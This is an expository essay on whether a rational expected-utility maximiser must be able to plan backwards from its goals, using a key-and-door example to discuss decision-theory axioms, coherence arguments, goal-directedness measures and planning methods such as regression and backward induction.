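# Must a rational utility maximiser be able to plan backwards from its goals?

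## The question, and the example of the key and the door

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Economists use it to explain why people buy insurance, philosophers use it to spell out what it is to take sensible means to one's ends, and computer scientists use it to define what a well-built artificial agent should do. The theory assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility, which for now can stand for how much the agent wants that outcome. The agent should then pick the action with the highest average utility, where likelier outcomes count for more. An agent that always does this is a utility maximiser.

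People plan backwards from goals in everyday life. Someone who wants a roast on the table at eight works out that it has to be in the oven by six, so they need to buy it by five and leave work early. One reason to think any rational utility maximiser must be able to do this is that an agent that wants something but cannot work out how to get it seems to be a poor maximiser. Whether every maximiser needs this ability is easiest to examine in a case small enough to calculate.

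An agent is in a room with a coin on the table and a locked door. The coin is worth 1 unit of utility to the agent, and a prize behind the door is worth 10. The agent can take the coin, which ends the episode. It can try the door without a key, in which case the door stays shut and the episode ends with a utility of 0. Or it can fetch a key, which lowers its utility by 1, and then try the door, which opens with probability 0.9.

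| Plan | How things can end | Probability | Utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try the door at once | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the key, then try the door | Prize, cost paid | 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| | No prize, cost paid | 0.1 | −1 | |

The last column is the expected utility of each plan: the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter, gives the general formula as

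EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

where the S's are the ways the world might be that the agent does not control, and each O is what the action A leads to if the world is that way. For the key there are two such ways, a key that works and a key that doesn't, so the sum is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. Taking the cost out first gives the same number more quickly: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

The gap between eight and one makes fetching the key an easy decision only for an agent that trusts the key. Let p be the agent's own probability that the key will open the door. Fetching the key is then worth 10p − 1, which exceeds the coin's 1 only if p is above 0.2. An agent that puts p at 0.1 values the trip at 0, the same as rattling the locked door, so it should take the coin even though it would like the prize.

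The 0.9 is a fact about the lock and p is a fact about the agent, so the two can differ. Even an agent that reasoned perfectly and fetched the key will be unlucky one time in ten, ending up at −1 when it would have been better off with the coin. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, gives the example of a man who sees a friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, steps out, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He was unlucky but not irrational, because rationality is about the best expected result given the information the agent has.

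### The terms, by way of the room

The utility function in the example is the list of numbers in the fourth column. The scale is arbitrary, so if we double every number and add 5, the coin becomes 7, the successful trip 23 and the failed trip 3, but the key still has a higher expected utility than the coin exactly when p is above 0.2.

Those numbers attach to final outcomes, meaning how things stand at the end of the episode, including any costs paid along the way. Thoma reports a rule from the decision theorist James Joyce that a description of an outcome must mention every circumstance whose presence or absence would matter to the agent. "Has the prize" is therefore too coarse for an agent that minds paying 1 to get it, because it omits the cost.

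A history is the full sequence of observations and actions that leads to a final outcome. In the example, the agent sees the locked door, goes for the key, sees that it has the key, tries the lock and sees the prize. Two histories can share a final outcome. For instance, the agent might be able to hum on the way to the key or keep quiet, and reach the prize either way. An agent that cared about the humming would need a utility function over histories. The agent in the example doesn't care, but the difference between histories and final outcomes will matter when we ask which behaviour a utility function can describe.

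A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, however the rule is computed. "At the start, fetch the key; with the key in hand, try the door" is a policy, and so is "at the start, take the coin". *Intelligent Agents* calls nearly the same notion the "agent function" and distinguishes it from the "agent program", which runs inside the agent and produces its actions. Its example is a vacuum cleaner that looks after two squares. The cleaner's behaviour could come from an enormous table with a row for every possible sequence of perceptions, or from three lines of code: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if on the left, go right; if on the right, go left. The policy is the same in both cases, but the programs are quite different. Most of the trouble with the key and the door comes from this difference between a policy and the program that produces it.

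Some programs contain a world model, which is information for predicting what each action will lead to in each state. In this room, the model has four items: taking the coin yields the coin; trying the door without the key yields nothing; fetching the key yields the key and reduces utility by 1; and trying the door with the key opens it nine times in ten. *Intelligent Agents* counts anything from simple circuits to complete scientific theories as a world model.

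Backward reasoning starts from the goal. The agent wants the prize, which is behind the door, so the door must be open. The door opens only with the key, so the agent must have the key. The agent can fetch the key right now, so the reasoning stops there. Aristotle describes the same procedure in *Nicomachean Ethics*. A doctor takes the goal of healing for granted and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do himself, which he does first. If he finds that a necessary step is impossible, he gives up.

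Planning backwards from a goal is now called backward chaining. The entry *Consequentialist cognition* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes it as one way of choosing actions by their predicted consequences, so there could be others.

### Five agents in the room

Imagine five agents, all of which want the prize at 10 and the coin at 1. They differ in what goes on inside them.

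The forward searcher uses the world model to try out sequences of actions, starting from its current position. Taking the coin scores 1, trying the door without the key scores 0, and getting the key and then opening the door scores 8. It chooses the sequence that scores 8 without considering what would have to be true for the door to open. Chess programs that look many moves ahead search in the same direction, and Arbital counts them without reservation as choosing by consequences.

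The habit agent takes whichever action has the higher stored value from earlier rounds, without searching. Fetching the key has ended up with a higher value than taking the coin, so it fetches the key. Arbital's nearest case is a rat that has learned a maze and repeats the turns that led it to the food pellets last time, which works as long as the walls don't move. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may do much the same, repeating what won last time without an explicit model of what moving the paddle leads to. Arbital calls such a program "pseudoconsequentialist". The "pseudo" refers to the missing forecast and shouldn't be taken to settle whether the program maximises anything.

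The uninformed agent can plan, but it takes the coin because it gives the key less than a 0.2 chance of opening the door. Perhaps it thinks the key is for a bicycle lock.

The unconnected agent has all the beliefs it needs to form the plan. It knows where the key is, that the key will very probably open the door, and that the prize is behind the door. But it never combines these beliefs, so it never considers the plan, and it also takes the coin. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, an essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, describes a similar agent, part of which predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the agent does. The unconnected agent differs in that it never makes the forecast, though it has the premises for one.

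The short-sighted agent considers only the next payoff. At the start, the coin gives 1, the door 0 and the key −1, so it takes the coin. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, calls an agent that looks one step ahead "greedy or myopic".

So the forward searcher and the habit agent fetch the key, and the uninformed, unconnected and short-sighted agents leave it where it is. Someone who watched each agent once would see two kinds of behaviour and could not tell that there were five kinds of agent.

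### Two readings of "utility maximiser"

Whether the person at the window can tell which of the five are utility maximisers depends on what the term means. On the behavioural reading, an agent is a utility maximiser if its choices can be described as maximising some expected utility, so watching will do, at least if it goes on long enough and covers enough situations. On the psychological reading, it counts as one only if real beliefs and desires in it produce its choices in the right way, so the person would have to look inside the agent.

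This is a specific case of a long dispute between behaviourists and mentalists. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) illustrates it with Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. The usual explanation is that Franz prefers to have coffee and believes that there is some at Starbucks and none in the office. Behaviourists take that preference and that belief to be a convenient way of describing what Franz does. Mentalists take them to be real states of Franz, as real as electrons, which also can't be seen directly. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. They argue against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the content of a science regularly goes beyond its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up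 as evidence for theories about how people lived.

In the room example, a behaviourist treats the forward searcher and the habit agent as equivalent for as long as they make the same choices, while a mentalist can say that only the forward searcher uses forecasts. The psychological reading requires slightly more than mentalism does. The unconnected agent may have real beliefs and a real desire for the prize, but they don't combine to produce anything.

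Thoma describes two views of what utilities are, which differ most clearly over the agents that take the coin. For a realist, utility is typically the strength of a desire, so it makes sense to say that the short-sighted agent values the prize at 10 but gives it up. For a constructivist, utilities only summarise preferences, and theorems justify using them by showing that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. A constructivist who knows only that the agent took the coin can't assume that the prize was worth 10 to it, because the coin may have been worth more to it all along. Thoma also reports a standing worry about the theorems, which is that the same agent can be represented in other ways too, and it isn't obvious why this representation should be the one that reveals what the agent believes and wants.

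Choosing one reading at the outset would settle a good part of the question by assumption. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically take the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha holds that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that the behaviouristic one is essential for saying how they ought to choose. The question about planning needs both readings, because "rational" concerns how agents ought to choose and "able" describes what they can do.

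### Three questions that sound like one

People who hear that an agent wants the prize expect it to go for the key. Arbital points out that inferring an action from a preference assumes the agent can connect the two. If the agent leaves the key, it is natural to conclude that it either didn't want the prize or isn't rational. The statement "a utility maximiser must be able to plan backwards" summarises this intuition, but it could mean any of three things.

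The claim could be that backward reasoning is part of the definition of a utility maximiser. Against this, Thoma notes that an action can be rational by the standards of expected utility theory even if the agent never used the theory to choose it. Thoma credits the economist Herbert Simon with the distinction between procedural and substantive rationality, roughly between how an agent decides and what it decides. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* classes the three-line vacuum cleaner as rational, given a suitable measure of success, although it has no information about its utility function. On the other side is a tradition that treats deliberation as essential. Aristotle, for example, allows that children and animals act voluntarily but denies that they choose, because he thinks choice results from deliberation. By that standard, the habit agent fetches the key without choosing to.

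The claim could instead be about practice. Perhaps an agent could in principle have the right policy without any planning, but no agent with finite memory and time could manage this in a world much bigger than one room. *Intelligent Agents* estimates that the lookup table for chess alone would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. But planning takes time too. *Agent Design Space* distinguishes perfect rationality, which ignores the cost of computing, from bounded rationality, which means doing the best one can within one's limits. Its example is a delivery robot that is about to run into somebody and has no time to work out the ideal way round. Practical limits might therefore favour backward reasoning in some situations and count against it in others.

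The claim could also be that reasoning backwards well is enough to make an agent a utility maximiser. Working back from the prize leads to the key whether the lock opens nine times in ten or one time in ten. But fetching the key is worth 8 at the higher odds and 0 at the lower, while the coin is worth 1 in both cases, so a utility maximiser would take the coin at the lower odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes an instrumentally rational person as someone who adopts suitable means to her ends. Much depends on whether "suitable" covers any means that would lead to the end or only those worth taking.

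## What the axioms of expected utility demand, and whether any behaviour meets them

Deciding whether a means is worth taking involves comparing gambles, because even a good key fails one time in ten. The best-known rules for doing this go back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Decision theorists call a gamble with known odds a lottery. Fetching the key is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of the prize and a 0.1 chance of nothing, at a cost of 1 either way. Taking the coin is a lottery with only one possible result. Textbooks usually give four axioms for an agent's preferences between lotteries.

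Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers the key trip to the coin, and the coin to rattling the locked door, it also prefers the key trip to rattling the door.

Continuity rules out results so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering. The agent ranks the coin between the best result of the trip (prize, cost paid) and the worst (no prize, cost paid), so at some probability of the best result it must be indifferent between the trip and the coin. In the room that probability is 0.2, the break-even chance for the key.

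Independence requires an agent to keep its preference between two options when the same chance of some other outcome is added to both. Suppose an agent prefers the key trip to the coin, and there is an even chance that a fire alarm will empty the building before the agent can act. The agent must then also prefer "alarm or key trip" to "alarm or coin", because the alarm is equally likely in both.

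Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy axioms like these, numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The numbers come from the continuity axiom. The worst outcome gets 0, the best gets 1, and each outcome in between gets the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The coin gets 0.2, and leaving empty-handed at no cost gets 0.1. The key trip then has an expected utility of 0.9 against the coin's 0.2, which is the earlier comparison of 8 with 1 on a different scale.

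This theorem derives utilities from an agent's preferences. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it doesn't need to calculate anything further.

### Savage's theorem, and a gap in it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage derived them from the agent's preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent ranks acts, and an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. "Fetch the key" assigns the prize less 1 to the states in which the key works and a loss of 1 to the rest. Savage proved that an agent whose ranking satisfies his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, for some utility function and some assignment of probabilities. The theorem therefore gives the agent's p as well as its utilities. If the agent is indifferent between staking a reward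 on the key working and staking it on drawing a white ball from an urn in which nine balls in ten are white, its p is 0.9. According to Joyce, Savage wanted axioms that people could accept as norms of rationality without already believing in expected utility.

Several of the axioms rest on an intuition about dominance. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced this principle only informally, to motivate two of his postulates. The principle is roughly that an agent should prefer an act outright if it would prefer that act whether or not some event happened. One postulate is that states in which two acts give the same result have no bearing on the choice between them. The other is that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state. Another axiom is completeness, and one argument for it is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would have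 two kinds of indifference, which would be inelegant. A commenter on the forum post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* doubts this argument, seeing nothing inelegant in having two.

Savage's axioms are motivated by dominance, but satisfying them does not guarantee that an agent will reject dominated acts. Wakker (1993) showed this in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, with an example of an agent that satisfies every axiom and is still willing to swap an act for one that is certain to turn out strictly worse. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that, in Savage's own very general setting, every agent satisfying the axioms is indifferent between some act and a clear improvement on it.

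The proof depends on Savage's probabilities adding up over finitely many events but not necessarily over infinitely many. As the post explains, an event with positive probability can then consist of infinitely many pieces that each have probability 0. Suppose "the key works" is such an event, number its pieces 1, 2, 3 and so on, and improve the prize by 1/n in piece n. The agent is better off in every case in which the key works. But the first million pieces together have probability 0, so improving them adds nothing to the expected utility, and each remaining piece improves by less than a millionth, so the total gain is less than a millionth. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so the total gain is 0 and the improved trip is still worth exactly 8.

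This result is much narrower than it sounds. A commenter objected that most of mathematics now uses probabilities that add up over infinitely many events, and the author agreed that the result doesn't apply there. Using such probabilities means giving up Savage's ambition to cover every conceivable act. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the result as conditional and lists other ways to block it, such as adding dominance as an explicit axiom or restricting the acts, outcomes or states. Without such restrictions, the proof for uncountably many states also needs an extra assumption from set theory. Wakker found that dominance always holds for acts with finitely many outcomes, and the room has only four outcomes.

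The debate matters more for the usual argument for the axioms, that an agent that violates them will do something it could have improved on for certain. Elliott Thornley argues in his post *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems people cite for this claim don't establish it. If Thornley is right, the case for the axioms needs premises beyond the theorems, but neither his argument nor the gap in Savage's theorem concerns planning. An agent that ignores an improvement because its expected value is 0 will ignore it whether it plans backwards, forwards or not at all.

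### What the axioms leave open

Each axiom so far restricts which preferences an agent can hold together. Someone could check the axioms against a list of an agent's preferences without knowing whether search, stored values or an oracle produced the list. The same is true of the axioms in Ethan Bolker's theorem for Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which agents rank propositions. So none of the standard theorems requires backward reasoning, and the forward searcher and the habit agent can satisfy the axioms equally well.

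Whether satisfying the axioms is enough to make something a utility maximiser depends on whether we take the behavioural or the psychological reading. The best-known ally of the behavioural reading outside economics is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He calls this taking the intentional stance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) develop this idea mathematically. They study when a system behaves as if it were an agent and leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. They cite the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas for the opposing view, that a thermostat may act in some ways as if it were an agent without being one. That view is close to the psychological reading, which Dietrich and List's mentalism also supports.

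Following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, McGregor and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty for the behavioural reading. We can't infer what an agent wants from its choices without knowing what it believes, or what it believes without knowing what it wants. An agent that takes the coin may want the prize but distrust the key, as the uninformed agent does. Or it may trust the key at 0.9 but value the prize at only 2, which makes the trip worth 0.8. The coin is the better choice in both cases, so we can't tell from the choice which is true.

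### A utility function for any policy

The short-sighted agent takes the coin although it wants the prize ten times as much, which looks like a clear failure to maximise utility. The triviality argument is that no policy can fail to maximise utility, because every policy maximises some utility function.

Daniel Dewey used a construction of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011), and Shah gives a simple version in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let U(h, a) be the utility of taking action a after history h. Set

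U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy then earns 1 at every step, and any policy that ever departs from it earns less. This works if the agent acts forever, but it can produce a tie in the room, where taking the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. If the same policy would try the door once it had the key, then fetching the key earns 0 and trying the door earns 1, the same total as taking the coin. We can break the tie by assigning utility 1 to a complete history only if every action in it is one the policy would take, and 0 to all other histories.

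Shah applies the construction to some unlikely agents. One is a robot that constantly twitches, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch. Another always picks the action whose name begins with the letter "A", so it would take the coin if that choice were labelled "accept the coin" and the key if that choice were relabelled "acquire the key". A third follows a rule that assigns a randomly chosen action to every possible history. All three maximise expected utility by this construction. Shah sees no way to exploit them, and it's hard to say what the twitching robot could lose.

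The axioms permit these agents because the axioms have almost nothing to apply to. If the world is deterministic and we know only which history the agent picks, there are no lotteries, so continuity and independence impose no constraint. Transitivity still applies, but we can satisfy it by ranking the chosen history above the others. In Shah's view, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is advice for an agent that already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes. That advice rules out very little behaviour when the outcomes are entire histories.

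One objection is that U plays no part in producing the choice. The robot twitches, but not because twitches are worth 1. We can't write U down until we know what the policy does in every situation, so U can't help us predict or explain what it does. On the psychological reading, then, the twitching robot isn't a utility maximiser. A behaviourist can answer that nobody claimed U was inside the robot, and that the 10 and the 1 are only a convenient summary of what the forward searcher does. That answer is only half convincing, because a summary ought to be shorter than what it summarises, and U is a complete copy of the policy.

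A utility function that values everything equally makes every policy optimal, so perhaps a real maximiser's behaviour must be the only optimal behaviour for some goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that this stricter condition excludes very little. They describe a control problem as an imagined environment plus a success signal that the system can't see, where the aim is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. Any deterministic behaviour is the unique optimum of some such problem. The proof uses an environment in which the first departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. An agent that takes the coin then behaves as if it believed that only agents that take the coin can succeed.

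Random behaviour does fail the stricter condition, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well. But nobody thinks that predictability makes something an agent. McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone, and they doubt that such a contrived belief would often be a fruitful way to explain a real agent. They also note that their framework ignores how an agent represents what it believes. For instance, someone may think that a jar holds seven biscuits but have no belief about whether that number squared is 49. Similarly, the unconnected agent believes every link between the key and the prize without believing that the key is a way to get the prize.

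### Utility over final outcomes

The main reply to the triviality argument is that a utility function has to be about something specific, chosen before we look at the behaviour. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their theorem is about agents that care only about the state of the world at some final time. It assumes that the world is deterministic and that the agent can see which state it is in.

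If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that case. The simplest example is an agent that always stays where it is, even though it could move from any state to any other. By staying in state A when it could move to B, the agent treats A as at least as good as B, and by staying in B when it could move to A, it treats B as at least as good as A. This holds for every pair of states, so the policy can be optimal only if they all have the same value.

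The general proof starts from a policy that is optimal for some values of the final states. Each earlier state then has the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to an available next state with the highest value. Two places might offer the same two next states, left and right, at the same moment. If the policy would go left from one place and right from the other, then left must be worth at least as much as right, and right at least as much as left, so they are worth the same. Each is worth as much as the final state that the policy goes on to reach from it, so those two final states are also equal in value. If such equalities link all the final states in a chain, then all the final states have the same value.

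The converse also holds. If the chain doesn't link all the final states, we can group tied states together. The policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so we can rank the groups and use the ranks as values. The policy is optimal for those values.

The theorem rules out an agent only if the agent is inconsistent about everything. Suppose that, in a version of the room where the key always works, an agent goes for the coin when it starts beside the table and for the prize when it starts in the corridor, although it could have reached either from both places. For both choices to be optimal, the coin and the prize must be equally good. But if the agent never chooses to end up with nothing, it is still optimal for values that rank the coin and the prize equally, and both above nothing.

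Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. A commenter adds that the theorem starts by assuming values for outcomes, whereas deriving such values from preferences is the main result of the classical theorems. On the other hand, the proof needs no money pumps (trades that bring an agent back to where it started, only poorer), and it extends to approximately optimal agents. Wentworth and Lorell accept that every policy is optimal for some rewards given along the way, and conclude that an agent that fails their test can maximise only something close at hand.

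The axioms don't require an agent to care about final outcomes, and Shah sees no reason to assume that it does. Defenders of the reply often argue that evolution and most ways of training AI systems favour agents that achieve results, which agents that wander in circles rarely do. This is a reasonable argument about how agents arise, but it can't show that rationality alone requires caring about outcomes. The disagreement is also partly verbal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* separates Shah's sense of "goal-directed", which includes behaving similarly across situations and gathering resources, from senses so broad that any behaviour would count. We have stipulated that the agents in the room care about the prize, the coin and the cost, so the question of whether they care about outcomes doesn't arise.

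### The same lottery by two routes

The toy theorem leaves out chance, but a simple test can include it. Suppose an agent is offered a direct choice between the coin and a lottery that pays the prize minus 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1, and it picks the lottery. Then suppose the same agent is put at the start, where fetching the key leads to exactly that lottery, and it takes the coin.

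Let u be any utility function over final outcomes. The first choice is strictly best only if

0.9 × u(prize, cost paid) + 0.1 × u(no prize, cost paid) > u(coin),

and the second is strictly best only if the left side is smaller than u(coin). Both can't be true, whatever numbers we put in. Both choices could be best in a tie, for example if the coin were worth 8, but then the agent wouldn't really prefer either option.

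| Agent | Offered the lottery or the coin | At the start | Does one utility function over final outcomes fit both choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward searcher | Lottery | Key | Yes |
| Habit agent | Lottery, if it has a stored value for such offers | Key | Yes |
| Uninformed agent | Lottery | Coin | Yes, because it expects a worse lottery from the key |
| Unconnected agent | Lottery | Coin | No, if we credit it with what follows from its beliefs |
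| Short-sighted agent | Lottery | Coin | No |

The uninformed agent makes the same two choices as the agents that fail. It passes because it gives the key a chance below 0.2, so given its beliefs, the two routes lead to different lotteries. The test therefore works only if we know what the agent believes, which is Hausman's difficulty again. A defender of the short-sighted agent could claim that it also gives the key such a low chance.

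We could also reconcile the agent's choices with the axioms by describing the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps the agent hates walking to the key, apart from the 1 unit already deducted for the walk. The direct offer involves no walk, so the two routes would then differ in something the agent cares about. This dislike would have to exceed 7 units to bring the trip's value from 8 to below that of the coin. We could test for it by seeing whether the agent avoids similar walks elsewhere. But if we allow a new dislike every time a choice looks wrong, we end up assigning utility to whole histories, and every agent then satisfies the axioms.

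So an agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and believes that the key leads to the lottery, has to treat fetching the key as it treats the lottery. This constraint is the closest the theory comes to requiring that agents connect means with ends, but an agent can meet it without reasoning backwards. The forward searcher meets it by trying out sequences, and the habit agent can meet it with two stored numbers.

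### How well a utility function predicts

A pass-or-fail test is crude for agents that sometimes make mistakes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett, they measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

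To make predictions, they need a model of an agent that pursues a goal with some level of skill. For a single decision, the model assigns each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given expected utility, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond the goal. MEG is the average of

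log(probability the model gives to the action taken) − log(1/number of actions),

using whichever β predicts best.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it, with utility 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, and the average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

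We can score the first choice in the room in the same way, with expected utilities of 8, 1 and 0 for the key, the coin and the door. An agent that always fetches the key scores log 3, or about 1.10, which is the maximum for three actions. One that always takes the coin scores about 0.20. Even that small score comes from a negative β, which describes the agent as mildly averse to utility. (MEG gives credit for reliably doing badly, since that is unlikely to be an accident too.)

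The score is low only because we fixed the utilities. If we instead allow any utility function over final outcomes, some function ranks the coin highest, and the coin-taker gets the full 1.10. One choice is too little evidence, but adding the direct offer of the lottery changes this, because a function that predicts one choice well predicts the other badly. The best-fitting function rates the coin and the lottery equally, which gives at most 0.41 out of a possible 1.79 for the two choices together.

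MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. MEG scores fell as they made the agent's actions more random, as one would hope. When they enlarged the goal to make it easier to reach, optimal agents had lower MEG scores for the utility function they were given, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The experiments were small, and computing MEG may be impractical in large environments.

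The triviality argument also applies to MEG unless the utility function is restricted. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions from the variables that utility can depend on, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Both are choices that the observer makes, much like Wentworth and Lorell's choice of final states.

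The measure also depends on the situations in which we watch the agent. A utility function may predict its behaviour well in familiar conditions and badly once they change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking at the algorithm inside a system might avoid this problem, though they think the methods are still immature. In the room, MEG gives the forward searcher and the habit agent the same score.

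## Backward reasoning and other ways of finding the same plan

The forward searcher and the habit agent get the same score for goal-directedness because they both fetch the key. Agents using several other well-known procedures would fetch it too. The procedures start from different points and need different information, so it helps to work through each one in the room example before asking why they all lead to the key.

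### Working back from the prize

In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) describe an early attempt to program reasoning from a goal. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) to imitate them. Its main method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

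Their everyday example is a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where he wants them to be is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start without a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop he needs one, so he needs a telephone.

In the room, the first difference is that the prize is behind the locked door. Means-ends analysis then leads back to the key by the same steps as the backward reasoning described earlier.

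GPS chooses actions by reasoning back from the goal but applies them to the present situation, so the plan grows forwards. In one worked example in the paper, GPS uses 16 goals to carry out three steps of logic. At one point it rejects a rule that would leave a difference no easier to remove than the one it was working on, and tries another rule.

GPS also checks whether each goal is worth achieving and seems achievable. But its methods compare differences, not utilities, so it would fetch a key that is unlikely to work as readily as one that is likely to, unless someone built those odds into the check.

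Classical planning, the branch of AI that deals with reliable actions and a fixed goal, has a stricter version of the same idea. We assume for now that the key always works. STRIPS, a standard language for such problems, describes an action by what must be true before it can be taken, what it makes true and what it makes false.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | Episode running | Has coin | Episode running |
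| Fetch the key | Episode running | Has key | Nothing |
| Open the door | Episode running, has key | Has prize | Episode running |

Planners call backward search "regression". Suda (2013), in *Duality in STRIPS planning*, gives the exact rule for a single step:

new subgoal = (old subgoal − what the action makes true) + what the action needs.

The search starts with the goal "has prize". Opening the door makes that true, so we remove it and add what opening the door needs, which gives the subgoal "episode running, has key". Fetching the key supplies the key and needs only a running episode, so the subgoal shrinks to "episode running". That is already true at the start, so the search stops. The plan is to fetch the key and then open the door.

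An action must not make any part of the current subgoal false. Taking the coin breaks this rule once the subgoal includes a running episode. Planners usually also require the action to make some part of the subgoal true. This rules out taking the coin at the first step too, because taking it doesn't help to get the prize. Suda notes that regression without this second requirement gives correct answers but wastes effort.

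Regression can't show whether the plan is worth carrying out either, because the table contains neither the odds nor the value of the coin.

### Calculating values from the last step

Backward induction also starts at the end, but it starts from every possible outcome, including the coin and the empty hands, and it passes back numbers instead of conditions. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) describe the usual procedure in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*. We start with the last decisions, calculate the expected utility of each option, and replace each decision with the highest expected utility among its options. We then do the same for the decisions just before them, and continue back to the first.

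Suppose the agent can still go back for the coin after fetching the key, so that it has a second decision to make. With the key in hand, trying the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the coin is worth 1, so holding the key is worth 9. This value leaves out the trip for the key because the agent has already made it, whatever it does next. Fetching the key is worth 9 − 1 = 8, after subtracting 1 for the trip. At the start, the coin is worth 1 and trying the locked door is worth 0, so the agent should fetch the key.

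If the key works only one time in ten, holding it is worth 1 and fetching it 0, so backward induction recommends the coin.

These procedures are easy to confuse because people call both of them "backward", but a program could do either without being able to do the other. Regression derives the subgoal "has key" without assigning it a value. Backward induction assigns a value of 9 to holding the key but never makes getting the key a subgoal.

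Programs that use backward induction often have to work forwards first. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, describes a program that grows a tree from the present situation, with a branch for each action and each possible result. The program can "roll back" the values from the ends to the root only once the tree has ends. The forward searcher might do the same after trying out its sequences.

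Subgoals and values differ less when actions are reliable and the agent has only one goal. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* considers a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. In the room with a perfect key, one round of calculation gives holding the key a value of 1 and the starting position a value of 0. A second round raises the starting position's value to 1. The situations with positive values are the same ones that regression's subgoals describe.

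Values can also be calculated forwards. LaValle (2020), in *Backward value iteration*, takes a problem with five states and four-step plans, in which the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Working back from the goal, he finds that the lowest cost is 6. In *Forward value iteration* he starts from the initial state, records the lowest cost of reaching each state, and again finds 6. The backward calculation also gives the lowest cost of reaching that goal from every other state, while the forward one gives the lowest cost of reaching every other state from that initial state. This symmetry depends on each action having a single known result. When chance is involved, the agent can't choose which result it gets, so it needs to know what all of them are worth before it can compare actions.

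### Searching forwards, or not at all

Forward search needs neither subgoals nor values for intermediate situations. The forward searcher scores each plan as a whole and picks the one worth 8, as before. If the coin is still available after the agent fetches the key, the only change is a fourth plan, worth 0, in which the agent fetches the key and then takes the coin. Newell and colleagues remarked in 1959 that no chess or checkers program had yet made essential use of subgoals, so programs were already choosing their moves without relying on them.

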